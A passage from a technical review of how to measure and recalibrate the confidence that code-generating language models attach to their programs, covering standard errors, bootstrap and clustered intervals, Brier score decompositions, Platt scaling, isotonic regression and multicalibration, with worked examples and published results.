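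A scorer that always states 0.5 gets exactly 0.25 on every program, so comparing against it adds no sampling error. The example scorer's advantage of 0.015 therefore has the same standard error as its Brier score, 0.029. The interval for this advantage runs from 0.071 better to 0.041 worse, so these 100 programs can't show whether the scorer does better than always stating 0.5.

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of *N*, so halving it takes four times as many programs. A difference of 0.015 equals two standard errors at about 1,500 programs. A study of that size has only about a 50% chance of a significant result, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. By our calculation from Miller's sample-size formula, an 80% chance of detecting this difference takes about 2,900 programs.

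The common formula for the standard error of a pass rate *r*, √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*N*), gives the wrong answer for Brier scores, because the score for a single answer can fall between 0 and 1, not just at either end. Miller found that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models had applied the formula to scores that can take such intermediate values. For the example's 0.235, the formula gives 0.042 instead of 0.029.

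### Comparing two scorers on the same programs

Suppose a second scorer gives 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 to the three groups that the first scorer gave 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Its Brier score is 0.211, which is 0.024 better than the first scorer's. If we combine the two scores' standard errors as though the scores were independent, the difference has a standard error of 0.036, which is too large to conclude that the second scorer is better.

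But both scorers rated the same programs, and a program that surprises one usually surprises the other. A paired comparison uses this by taking the difference in squared error for each program:

| First scorer | Second scorer | First minus second, correct programs | First minus second, incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.03 (35 programs) | 0.17 (15 programs) |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.09 (12 programs) | 0.11 (18 programs) |
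| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 (3 programs) | 0 (17 programs) |

The differences average 0.024, as before, but their standard deviation is only 0.085. The standard error is therefore 0.0085 and the interval runs from 0.007 to 0.041, so the second scorer is better. Pairing did not narrow the interval in the comparison with the constant 0.5, because the constant's squared error never varies.

The *bootstrap* finds an interval by simulation:

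1. Draw 100 programs at random from the 100, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Average the differences in squared error over the programs drawn.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages.

For a plain average, the formula gives nearly the same interval as the bootstrap, which Miller considers unnecessary in that case. The bootstrap is useful for skill scores and AUROC, which are not plain averages. The evaluator must recompute the whole measure on every draw, including the base rate if the measure uses one.

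Overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equally good. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, used the paired bootstrap on about 1,500 questions from a prediction market. Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.183 (interval 0.173 to 0.193), and the newer Opus 4.6 had 0.192 (interval 0.181 to 0.203). These intervals overlap, and the difference is only about 1.2 standard errors in an unpaired test (our calculation). But the interval for the paired difference excluded zero, so the newer model did worse on these questions.

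Kaddour and colleagues used separate intervals of this kind to judge that their coding agents' AUROCs before and after the attempt did not differ significantly. Both estimates concern the same 100 attempts, so a paired bootstrap would be the proper test, though differences this small might well not be significant on that test either. The three models' agreement is also weaker support than three separate studies would give, because all three worked on the same tasks.

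### Several programs for one problem

Researchers often sample several programs per problem, and programs for the same problem are not independent. Suppose an evaluation has ten problems with ten programs each. The model misreads one problem every time, and the scorer gives all ten of the resulting wrong programs a confidence of 0.9. Another set of ten problems might contain no such problem, or two. A bootstrap that resamples single programs would nearly always include between 4 and 17 of these wrong programs. A bootstrap that resamples whole problems, each with all its programs, includes none of them in 35% of draws and at least 20 in 26%. The second bootstrap gives the right interval because it reflects how results could vary between sets of problems.

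Miller's formula for *clustered* standard errors does the same without simulation. It adds up the deviations from the average within each problem, squares each problem's total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by *N*. For the example's 100 programs, the result depends on how strongly the squared errors of programs for the same problem are correlated (our calculation, for ten problems with ten programs each):

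| Correlation within a problem | Standard error | Equivalent number of independent programs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.029 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 0.048 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 0.067 | 18 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 10 |

On a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Klassert's data include ten programs per problem, so the standard errors there should also be clustered, by problem.

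Clusters can also be larger than a problem. Spiess and colleagues took their 1,988 functions from 50 Python projects, and functions in one project share a style, libraries and tests. Faulty labels also cluster by project. The benchmark's author found that about 7% of the tests failed on the original code, but 31 of the 50 projects had no failures. An interval meant to cover new projects should be calculated by resampling whole projects.

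Drawing more programs per problem still helps, but it reduces only part of the sampling error. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) separates *data noise*, which comes from the choice of problems, from *prediction noise*, which comes from the model writing a different program each time. Averaging *K* programs per problem divides the prediction noise variance by *K* but doesn't reduce the data noise. In an example of Miller's, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across problems, two answers per problem cut the variance of the average by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

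Wang compared over 100,000 pairs of models and found that prediction noise is usually the larger part of the noise in a paired comparison. On HumanEval, with models near 50% accuracy, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of 11 percentage points to reach significance. Pairing lowers this to 8, and adding averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. These results are for accuracy. Squared errors could behave differently because a scorer may give all ten programs for a problem nearly the same confidence.

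The spread of scores across repeated runs of a benchmark measures only prediction noise, which is how much the score varies on the same tasks. It does not show how well the score would hold on other tasks. Wang criticises the published intervals for Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for this reason.

### How many problems the benchmarks have

Most code benchmarks are too small to detect the differences that studies of confidence report. The table uses the standard deviations from the running example, 0.287 for a scorer compared with a constant 0.5 and 0.085 for two similar scorers, and assumes one program per problem. Real scorers will have other standard deviations, so the last two columns are only a guide.

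| Benchmark | Problems | Difference from a constant that reaches two standard errors | Difference between similar scorers that reaches two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) | 75 | 0.066 | 0.020 |
| Defects4J, one-line bugs | 120 | 0.052 | 0.016 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.045 | 0.013 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| MBPP (short Python functions) | 880 | 0.019 | 0.006 |
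| DyPyBench (lines from Python projects) | 1,988 | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| SStubs (one-line repairs) | 3,000 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

Spiess and colleagues used five of these sets and published Brier scores without intervals. They warn that the 120 bugs from Defects4J may not give a full picture of calibration. GPT-3.5 fixed only 23 of them (our calculation), so the study's evidence about the model's confidence in correct repairs on that set comes from just those 23 cases.

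The usual intervals are also too narrow on small question sets. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) respond to Miller with simulations in which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap's coverage was also below 95%, and the clustered formula failed when there was little data. Wang considers the standard method adequate above about 100 questions. For plain accuracy, the disputed error is modest and much smaller than the error from ignoring clusters.

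The error can be far larger for a Brier score when failures are rare. Suppose a scorer gives 0.95 to 20 programs that each have a 0.9 chance of being correct. All 20 will pass with a probability of 12%. If they do, every squared error is 0.0025, so the standard error is zero and every bootstrap draw is identical. The interval is then a single point at 0.0025, while the expected score is 0.0925.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval, which can be adapted to this case. If every pass rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand, 20 passes out of 20 give a 95% interval of 0.84 to 0.999 for the true pass rate. At a confidence of 0.95, a true rate *q* gives an expected Brier score of 0.9025 − 0.9*q*, so the interval for the score is 0.004 to 0.147 (our calculation), which is wide but contains the correct score. With several levels of confidence, an evaluator can draw a plausible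 rate for each level, compute the score, and repeat the process to get an interval.

### Why the parts are harder to estimate than the score

Calculating Murphy's calibration term and resolution requires the share of programs that are correct at each confidence level, and each share is calculated from only some of the programs. Suppose ten programs each have a 0.65 chance of being correct, and a scorer gives each a confidence of 0.65. The observed share correct will typically differ from 0.65 by about 0.15. The calibration term squares these differences, so positive and negative ones add up instead of cancelling.

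Take a perfectly calibrated scorer with 100 programs, ten at each of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. These are its expected results (our calculation):

| | True value | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty term | 0.250 | 0.248 |
| Calibration term | 0 | 0.017 |
| Resolution | 0.083 | 0.098 |
| Brier score | 0.168 | 0.168 |

Sampling error tends to make a scorer look both less calibrated and more informative than it is. The errors in the parts cancel in the total, so the Brier score itself is right on average. Sampling error overstates resolution even more for a scorer that assigns confidences at random. With ten equal bins, 100 programs and a base rate of 0.5, the random scorer's expected resolution is 0.0225, almost half the example scorer's resolution.

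Using fewer bins reduces this inflation but discards information. Consider a bin from 0.8 to 1 with two programs, an incorrect one at 0.82 and a correct one at 0.98. The average confidence is 0.9 and the share correct is 0.5, so Murphy's terms for this bin give 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.41. The actual Brier score is 0.336, because the scorer ranked the two correctly and the bin ignores that. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, give the missing terms:

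Brier score = uncertainty term + calibration term − resolution + within-bin variance − 2 × within-bin covariance.

The within-bin variance is the variance of the confidences inside each bin, and the within-bin covariance measures how much confidence and correctness rise together. In this bin they are 0.0064 and 0.04. Adding the variance and subtracting twice the covariance gives 0.41 + 0.0064 − 0.08 = 0.336. On 4,928 forecasts of sea temperature, Stephenson and colleagues found that the sum of Murphy's three terms exceeded the true Brier score by up to 25% with few bins. They suggest counting the two extra terms as part of resolution, which makes resolution depend much less on the number of bins.

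The position of the bins also affects how calibrated a model appears. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) plotted 92 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got three very different pictures of calibration. They trace much of the instability of equally filled bins to repeated forecasts that fall exactly on the edge of a bin, and say that this instability can persist in large datasets. Code models that state their confidence in round percentages are prone to this problem. If half of the programs have a confidence of exactly 0.9, the result can depend on whether the software puts 0.9 in the bin below or the bin above. If there are only a few distinct values, it is safer to treat each one as its own group.

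### Subtracting the bias

Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, show that the usual estimate of the calibration term is too high and that of the uncertainty term too low, while resolution can err either way. Their correction estimates how much of each term is noise. For a group with *n* programs and a share correct *o*, the noise in the share has an estimated variance of *o*(1 − *o*)/(*n* − 1). In the running example:

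| Confidence | *n* | *o* | Estimated variance | Weighted by share of programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 0.70 | 0.0043 | 0.0021 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 0.40 | 0.0083 | 0.0025 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 0.15 | 0.0067 | 0.0013 |
| All | 100 | | | 0.0060 |

The base rate is also an estimate, with a variance of 0.25/99 = 0.0025. The correction then has three steps:

- Subtract 0.0060 from the calibration term, which falls from 0.0325 to 0.0265.
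- Subtract 0.0060 from resolution and add 0.0025, which takes it from 0.0475 to 0.0441.
- Add 0.0025 to the uncertainty term, which rises from 0.25 to 0.2525.

The three terms still add up to 0.235 after the correction. Bröcker (2012), in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, warns that the uncorrected terms overstate how much recalibration can improve the score. In the example, the best score that recalibration could reach is 0.2025 according to the uncorrected terms and 0.208 according to the corrected ones.

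The correction assumes that the programs are independent and that each group has at least two of them, since the variance within a group can't be estimated from one program. It can also produce a negative calibration term when the observed shares happen to match the confidences more closely than chance would usually allow. Ferro and Fricker prove that no decomposition can be completely unbiased. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, finds that the corrected terms vary more from sample to sample than the uncorrected ones.

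### Letting the data choose the groups

Token probabilities give nearly every program its own confidence, so neither Murphy's groups nor the correction can work without bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues replace hand-picked bins with *isotonic regression*, which fits the best set of probabilities that never fall as confidence rises. (The same method can recalibrate a scorer.) Eight invented programs show how it works:

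| Confidence | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fitted probability | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

1. Sort the programs by confidence and start with each label as the estimate.
2. Look for a place where the estimate falls. The first is from 1 at 0.30 to 0 at 0.40, so pool these two programs and give both their average, 1/2.
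3. The next estimate, 0 at 0.55, is below 1/2, so it joins the pool, which now averages 1/3.
4. The estimate falls again from 1 at 0.80 to 0 at 0.90. Pooling them gives 1/2, which is below the 1 at 0.65, so that program joins too and the average becomes 2/3.
5. The estimates no longer fall anywhere, so stop.

Each term is then a difference between two Brier scores, as in Siegert's version of Murphy's decomposition. The original confidences score 0.244, the fitted probabilities 0.167 and the base rate 0.25, so the calibration term is 0.244 − 0.167 = 0.077 and resolution is 0.25 − 0.167 = 0.083. If each of the eight programs had formed its own group, the fitted probabilities would have equalled the labels, and resolution would have reached its maximum of 0.25 but been meaningless.

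This method requires no choice of bins, its terms always add up to the Brier score, and neither calibration nor resolution can be negative. When the share of correct answers already rises with confidence, as in the running example, the method pools nothing and gives the same result as Murphy's decomposition.

The method assumes that a higher confidence never means a lower chance of being correct. This is reasonable for most scorers, but it hides the information in a scorer whose scale is reversed. For the reversed scorer in the last section, isotonic regression pools all 100 programs and gives a resolution of zero, whereas Murphy's formula gave 0.0475.

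Isotonic regression also reduces the inflation without removing it. We calculate that random confidences for 100 programs, with a base rate of 0.5, have an expected resolution of 0.010 with this method, compared with 0.0225 with ten bins. According to theory cited by Dimitriadis and colleagues, halving the error in the fitted probabilities takes eight times as many programs when confidences are continuous, but only four times as many when the scorer uses a few fixed values.

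To test whether a calibration term is above zero, Dimitriadis and colleagues simulate what a calibrated scorer would produce. They keep the confidences, randomly label each program correct with its stated probability, and repeat the analysis many times. An ordinary bootstrap is a poor test because the term can't be negative and resampling adds noise that pushes it higher. For the example scorer, the simulation gives an average calibration term of 0.005, and the scorer's own term, 0.0325, is more than six times that. Most of the evidence comes from the 50 programs at 0.9, where a calibrated scorer would have had about 45 correct, give or take 2, and this one had 35. So 100 programs are enough to establish that the scorer is overconfident, but not whether it beats a constant confidence of 0.5.

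The simulation treats every program as independent, an assumption that Dimitriadis and colleagues acknowledge may not hold in practice. With ten programs per problem, the simulation would underestimate chance deviations, so a calibrated model could appear miscalibrated. Keeping one randomly chosen program per problem avoids this but makes the test less sensitive.

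## Recalibrating a scorer before judging it

An overconfident scorer can still give useful information, so evaluators have to decide whether to recalibrate its confidences before computing the Brier score. Scoring the raw confidences shows how good they are without correction, while recalibrating first shows how much information they contain apart from errors in their scale.

Recalibrating first can change which of two scorers has the better Brier score. The more overconfident version of the example scorer, which gives 0.95, 0.85 and 0.7 to the three groups, has a raw Brier score of 0.355. Suppose another scorer is perfectly calibrated and gives 0.6 to half of the programs and 0.4 to the other half. Its raw score is 0.24, which is better. Recalibration lowers the overconfident scorer's score to 0.203 and leaves the other's at 0.24, so the overconfident scorer then has the better score.

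The right comparison depends on who will use the confidences. A developer who sees "90%" beside a suggestion and has no labelled data needs the raw number to be accurate. A team with test results from past programs can fit a correction, so it should choose the scorer with the better Brier score after recalibration. Evaluators can easily report both the raw and recalibrated scores.

### Fitting the correction on separate problems

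Recalibration fits a function to labelled programs, and the fit partly follows chance patterns in their labels, so evaluators who score the corrected confidences on the same programs will get a Brier score that is too low. In the running example, replacing each confidence with its observed share of correct programs gives 0.203 on the same 100 programs. We estimate that the same replacements would score about 0.214 on 100 new programs.

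The usual procedure avoids this by fitting and scoring on different problems:

1. Divide the problems into five parts, keeping all the programs for a problem together.
2. Fit the correction on four of the parts.
3. Apply it to the fifth part and record the squared errors.
4. Repeat until each part has been the test part once, then average all the squared errors.

Evaluators who are choosing among several corrections should compare them on a further set of problems. Otherwise, they may just pick the one that happened to suit the test problems.

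### Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression

*Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*. It converts a confidence *p* to log odds, *x* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and returns

recalibrated confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(*ax* + *b*)).

An *a* between 0 and 1 pulls the log odds towards zero, which corrects extreme confidences, and a negative *b* lowers every confidence. Software finds the two numbers by logistic regression, which minimises log loss. In the running example, *a* = 0.71 and *b* = −0.72, which changes the confidences 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.70, 0.40 and 0.15 (our calculation). These match the observed shares only because the shares happen to lie close to a curve of this shape. Some studies use ln *p* instead of the log odds, which gives a different curve.

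*Temperature scaling* leaves out *b*, so a confidence above 0.5 stays above 0.5. It therefore can't lower the 0.6 group's confidence to 0.4, the fraction of that group that is correct. Its best fit in the example gives confidences of 0.73, 0.55 and 0.35, with a Brier score of 0.217. This may be why *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* found temperature scaling generally ineffective.

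*Histogram binning* sorts the programs used for fitting into ranges of confidence, then replaces every confidence in a range with the share of those programs in the range that are correct. It can follow a relationship of any shape between confidence and correctness, but each range needs enough programs to give a reliable share.

*Isotonic regression*, the pooling method from the last section, can also serve as the correction. With few programs, it often gives those at the ends of the scale a confidence of exactly 0 or 1, so a single program with an unexpected result can make the score much worse.

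A more flexible correction needs more labelled programs. Suppose a scorer's confidences contain no information and half of the programs are correct, so the best possible Brier score is 0.25. Each number fitted to *N* programs adds about 0.25/*N* to the expected score on new programs. With 100 programs, Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, therefore gives about 0.255, and binning with ten equally filled ranges, which fits ten, gives about 0.275 (our calculation). With 1,000 programs, the scores are 0.2505 and 0.2525, so the choice of method hardly matters.

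Spiess and colleagues chose Platt scaling because some of their datasets had a few hundred examples or fewer. When they fitted it to random subsets of different sizes, it could take more than 64 examples to reach positive skill, and results kept improving into the hundreds. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, which had larger fitting sets, replacing Platt scaling with binning or isotonic regression changed the Brier score by only about 0.01.

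The number of failures among the examples also matters. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, recalibrated confidence in answers to mathematics problems and found that 50 examples lowered ECE substantially. Harder problems needed fewer examples. One model answered 82% of an easy set correctly and 35% of a hard one, so 50 random examples would include about 9 errors if they came from the easy set and about 32 if they came from the hard one. With few errors, it is hard to tell how overconfident the model is. Ma and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling more errors. Anyone who does this has to weight the examples back to their natural proportions, or the recalibrated confidences will be too low.

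### Why recalibration can't improve the ranking

If the corrected confidence always rises with the original confidence, recalibration keeps the programs in the same order. AUROC therefore stays the same, and a reviewer who checks the 20 programs with the lowest confidence will check the same 20. Any improvement in the Brier score comes from better calibration.

Platt scaling preserves the order of the programs when *a* is positive. If higher confidence went with lower correctness in the fitting data, *a* is negative and the order reverses, so an AUROC of 0.3 becomes 0.7. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two programs but can give them the same value. Histogram binning gives all programs in a range the same value, and it can reverse the order of programs in different ranges if the higher range has, by chance, a lower share correct.

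Spiess and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's P(True) on HumanEval had an AUROC of 0.73, and that Platt scaling reduced its ECE from 0.37 to 0.11. Across their datasets and scorers, AUROC was closely related to the skill score after recalibration but only weakly related to ECE.

### What recalibration did for early code models

Spiess and colleagues released their study in 2024 and presented it in 2025 at ICSE, a software engineering conference. Later work on code followed its approach. They tested GPT-3.5, Codex and the 16-billion-parameter CodeGen2, all now outdated. Each model gave one output per task. The tasks were writing functions (HumanEval and MBPP), completing lines (DyPyBench) and repairing one-line bugs (Defects4J and SStubs). An output was correct if it passed all the tests, except on SStubs, which has no tests and required an exact match. The five scorers were the product of the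 token probabilities, their average, P(True) with and without division by the total for "True" and "False", and a stated percentage. They applied Platt scaling with five random folds. Functions from the same project could fall into different folds, so the line-completion results apply to projects for which a team already has labels.

The raw confidences were nearly all worse than stating the base rate. By our count, 60 of the 65 combinations of model, dataset and scorer had negative skill, and the best reached only 0.05. GPT-3.5's results on HumanEval show how much the scale of the confidences mattered:

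| Scorer | AUROC | Raw skill score | Skill score after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | 0.77 | −1.70 | 0.15 |
| Average token probability | 0.61 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| P(True) | 0.73 | −0.47 | 0.12 |
| P(True), divided by the total | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Stated percentage | 0.54 | −0.24 | −0.05 |

The product of the token probabilities had the worst raw Brier score and the best recalibrated one. A function has many tokens, so the product is close to 0 for nearly every function. Its raw score of 0.62 is therefore close to 0.65, the pass rate, which is the score for always giving a confidence of 0. But functions with a larger product passed more often, and Platt scaling could use this relationship to convert the products into better-calibrated probabilities.

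Across all models and tasks, Platt scaling lowered the average ECE from 0.32 to 0.03, but skill scores were still low. None of the 65 combinations exceeded 0.15, and 34 were at zero or below. Nineteen reached 0.05, the minimum that the German weather service requires of a good forecast, according to Spiess and colleagues. Exact-match labels gave much higher skill on line completion, where Codex reached 0.43.

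GPT-3.5's P(True) had no skill on line completion, even after Platt scaling. Spiess and colleagues added five earlier completions to the prompt and told the model whether each was correct. Random examples did not help, but examples chosen for their similarity to the current task gave a skill score of 0.08 before recalibration and 0.15 after it. The similar examples therefore added information about which lines were correct, which recalibration alone could not do, but the method needs a store of labelled completions to search.

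*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) applied Platt scaling and isotonic regression to several scorers on two benchmarks. Both methods lowered the Brier score substantially, but the scorers again showed little skill. The best skill score was 0.041, for a scorer based on the least confident tenth of the tokens.

### How a useless scorer comes to look calibrated

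If confidence has no relation to correctness, the best value of *a* in Platt scaling is 0. The raw confidence then drops out of the formula, and every program gets the same value, the base rate of the fitting data. On new programs from the same source, this value will be close to the share of programs that are correct, so ECE will be close to 0. Spiess and colleagues call this "bucket collapse". They leave out the ECE of any recalibrated scorer with a skill score below 0.05, since a low ECE would be misleading.

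Their averages show the effect. After Platt scaling, ECE averaged 0.03 over all the scorers but 0.05 over those with a skill score of at least 0.05, so the useful scorers looked slightly worse calibrated than the rest. Collapse probably also explains much of the low ECE (0.01) that Kaddour and colleagues obtained by recalibrating GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews, since those reviews had an AUROC of only 0.58. A collapsed scorer can be recognized by its skill score, which stays close to 0.

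### Reusing a correction on other tasks

To see whether a correction can be fitted once and reused, Spiess and colleagues fitted Platt scaling on one dataset and applied it to another. This worked between HumanEval and MBPP, which both consist of short Python functions and have similar pass rates. For GPT-3.5's divided P(True), the average skill score fell only from 0.14 to 0.12.

A correction fitted on line completion failed badly on whole functions. Spiess and colleagues tested corrections on functions, using the product of the token probabilities as the confidence measure. The average skill score was 0.12 when they fitted the correction on functions and −1.28 when they fitted it on lines, and ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.54. GPT-3.5 passed 33% of the line tasks but 65% and 72% of the function tasks, and a whole function has a far smaller product than a single line. Small products were associated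 with failure on the line tasks, so the correction fitted there gave functions an average confidence of roughly 0.14 (our estimate from the ECE), although about two thirds of them passed.

Corrections can also fail when only the model changes. Ma and colleagues fitted isotonic regression to a Qwen model's confidence on a set of easy mathematics problems and applied it to a Llama model on the same set. The Llama model's ECE rose by 0.458 compared with its raw confidences. Problem difficulty also mattered. A correction fitted to the Llama model on easy problems lowered its ECE on hard ones by 0.209, but one fitted on hard problems raised its ECE on easy ones by 0.189. This is probably because the correction fitted on easy problems reduced confidence only slightly, which still helped on hard problems, while the one fitted on hard problems reduced it too much for easy ones.

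These failures mean that a team should refit its correction when it changes models or starts a different kind of work, and that a recalibrated score applies only to programs like those used for fitting.

### Recalibrating by language, length and difficulty

If tasks differ this much, a single correction for all of them may be too crude. In *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025) recalibrated confidence using groups of programs based on programming language, code length and complexity. They used the benchmark's difficulty rating for complexity where there was one. *Multicalibration* means that confidence is calibrated within every group at once. The groups can overlap, since a program can be both long and written in Rust.

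Campos and colleagues used three models with public weights: Qwen3-Coder-30B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Each model wrote ten programs for every problem in three benchmarks. LiveCodeBench has 1,055 Python competition problems, MultiPL-E is HumanEval translated into 18 other languages, and the part of McEval they used has 1,707 problems in 40 languages. When they split the data, they kept all translations of a problem in the same part.

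The raw confidence was the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole response, including the model's reasoning. Platt scaling and histogram binning ignored the groups, and four other methods used them:

- LINR adds a fixed amount to the confidence for each group that a program belongs to, and chooses the amounts that minimise the Brier score.
- LOGR is a version of LINR that minimises log loss.
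- IGHB looks for the combination of group and confidence range with the largest error, shifts the confidences there, and repeats.
- IGLB does the same with wider, overlapping ranges, and fits a curve like Platt scaling's to each instead of shifting it. It stops when the Brier score on a separate set of problems no longer improves.

The table gives the skill scores for the raw confidences and four of the methods, along with averages we calculated. The study has no DeepSeek result for LiveCodeBench because the researchers could not reliably extract that model's code.

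| Benchmark | Model | Raw | Platt scaling | Histogram binning | LINR | IGLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-Coder | −0.543 | 0.377 | 0.383 | 0.463 | 0.480 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-OSS | −0.075 | 0.187 | 0.237 | 0.721 | 0.764 |
| MultiPL-E | Qwen3-Coder | −0.350 | 0.064 | 0.066 | 0.304 | 0.221 |
| MultiPL-E | GPT-OSS | −2.073 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.115 | 0.103 |
| MultiPL-E | DeepSeek | −1.634 | 0.125 | 0.119 | 0.242 | 0.151 |
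| McEval | Qwen3-Coder | −0.243 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.297 | 0.317 |
| McEval | GPT-OSS | −0.228 | 0.097 | 0.094 | 0.251 | 0.258 |
| McEval | DeepSeek | −0.670 | 0.093 | 0.112 | 0.447 | 0.479 |
| Average | | −0.727 | 0.147 | 0.155 | 0.355 | 0.347 |

Using groups did not guarantee an improvement over Platt scaling. LOGR averaged 0.153, about the same as Platt scaling, and IGHB averaged −0.299. IGHB's stopping rule may explain its low score, because it allows a group's squared calibration error to be as large as 0.05 divided by the group's share of the programs. The uncertainty term is at most 0.25, so an error that large can greatly reduce skill.

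LINR and IGLB more than doubled the skill of Platt scaling, but much of this gain may come from learning each group's base rate. LINR changes only the average confidence of each group, and on average it did slightly better than IGLB, which also corrects the confidences within groups. Adjusting a group's average can make a large difference, as with Qwen3-Coder's Rust programs on McEval. Their raw squared calibration error was 0.556, so most of them must have failed despite high confidence. Platt scaling applies the same correction to every language and left an error of 0.250, while LINR reduced it to 0.037 and IGLB to 0.036.

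Language was the most useful single grouping on McEval, and complexity was the least useful. Knowing that a model is bad at Rust is useful, but it doesn't require the model's confidence, and it can't help a team that works only in Rust choose between programs. Comparing the recalibrated scores with predictions based only on the pass rates of each program's groups would show how much the token probabilities add. Campos and colleagues did not include this comparison.

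GPT-OSS's skill score of 0.764 on LiveCodeBench is so high that it needs another explanation. Campos and colleagues report that the model failed mainly by producing no code, and that 90.8% of the programs it did produce were correct. They measured the length of the extracted code, so a response without code would probably fall into the group of shortest programs. We infer that the correction partly detects missing code, which a simple script could do.

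A rough calculation supports this. Before recalibration, 51.1% of GPT-OSS's confidences were on the correct side of 0.5. If nearly all the confidences were above 0.5, about 51% of its responses were correct. A script that assigned a confidence of 0 to responses without code and 0.908 to the others would then have a skill score of about 0.81, higher than any method in the table. Qwen3-Coder's results also support this, but less strongly. When Campos and colleagues left out its responses without code, IGLB's skill score fell from 0.480 to 0.416.

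With those responses left out, they also compared three ways of averaging Qwen3-Coder's token probabilities, and histogram binning gave these results:

| Tokens averaged | ECE | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response, including reasoning | 0.050 | 0.278 |
| Code only | 0.014 | 0.119 |
| Last 40 tokens | 0.025 | 0.046 |

Scoring the whole response gives the worst ECE but by far the best skill score. Choosing a scorer by ECE would therefore discard the information in the model's reasoning.

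### Recalibration inside a code editor

Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?*, tested recalibration using data from developers at work. They presented the study at FSE, another software engineering conference, in July 2026. The data covered about 24.8 million suggestions in Java, Python and Kotlin that Mellum, a 4-billion-parameter model from JetBrains, made to users of a code editor between January and July 2025. Each suggestion was labelled 1 if the developer accepted it, which happened 26% of the time. Acceptance is not the same as correctness, since a developer may reject correct code that doesn't do what they intended, or accept code with a bug.

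The researchers fitted Platt scaling on 20,039 code samples, where the label depended on how closely the model's text resembled the original code. They then applied it to the suggestions in the editor:

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.301 | 0.300 | −0.558 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.092 | 0.195 | −0.015 |
| Always the acceptance rate | – | 0.192 | 0 |

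Platt scaling removed most of the miscalibration, but the corrected confidence still scored slightly worse than always stating the acceptance rate. Koohestani and colleagues therefore conclude that a general correction does not consistently make confidence more useful. Separate corrections for each language made little difference, slightly improving the results for Python and slightly worsening them for Java and Kotlin.

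Part of the problem was that the correction came from different data with a different label. An ECE of 0.092 implies a calibration term of at least 0.0085, so a correction fitted on the editor's own records could have reached a skill score of about 0.03 or more (our calculation). Because this is a lower limit, it doesn't show how much information the confidences contained about acceptance.

Koohestani and colleagues also updated the correction for each developer as new records came in. The average skill score was 0.020, with 0.009 for the least active developers and 0.024 for the most active. A separate correction for each project of each developer did no better overall and scored −0.040 where there were few records. The personal corrections had a much better average Brier score than the general one, 0.166 compared with 0.195. But their skill score, which compares them with a running estimate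 of the acceptance rate, was barely above 0. Most of the improvement in the Brier score therefore seems to come from differences in how often people accept suggestions, much as the gains from grouping programs may come from differences between languages.

In a related survey of 153 professional developers, the typical rating for the usefulness of a reliability signal was 3 out of 5, and developers preferred colours to numbers. A colour still depends on calibration if it is meant to mark, for example, code with less than a 50% chance of being correct.

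### Lower calibration error without better selection

*Beyond Confidence: Rethinking Uncertainty Calibration in Deep Code Models* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) studied models that classify code instead of writing it. The models either judged whether a C function was vulnerable or predicted what kind of defect, if any, a program had. Confidence here is about whether the model's classification is correct. The researchers tested seven models and 13 scorers, and fitted each correction on data separate from the test set.

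Besides ECE and the Brier score, Rathnasuriya and Yang measured how accurate the remaining classifications were as they discarded more and more of the least confident ones. AUARC is the average of this accuracy over all discard rates. If confidence has no relation to correctness, AUARC equals the model's ordinary accuracy, so a useful scorer's AUARC has to be higher than that.

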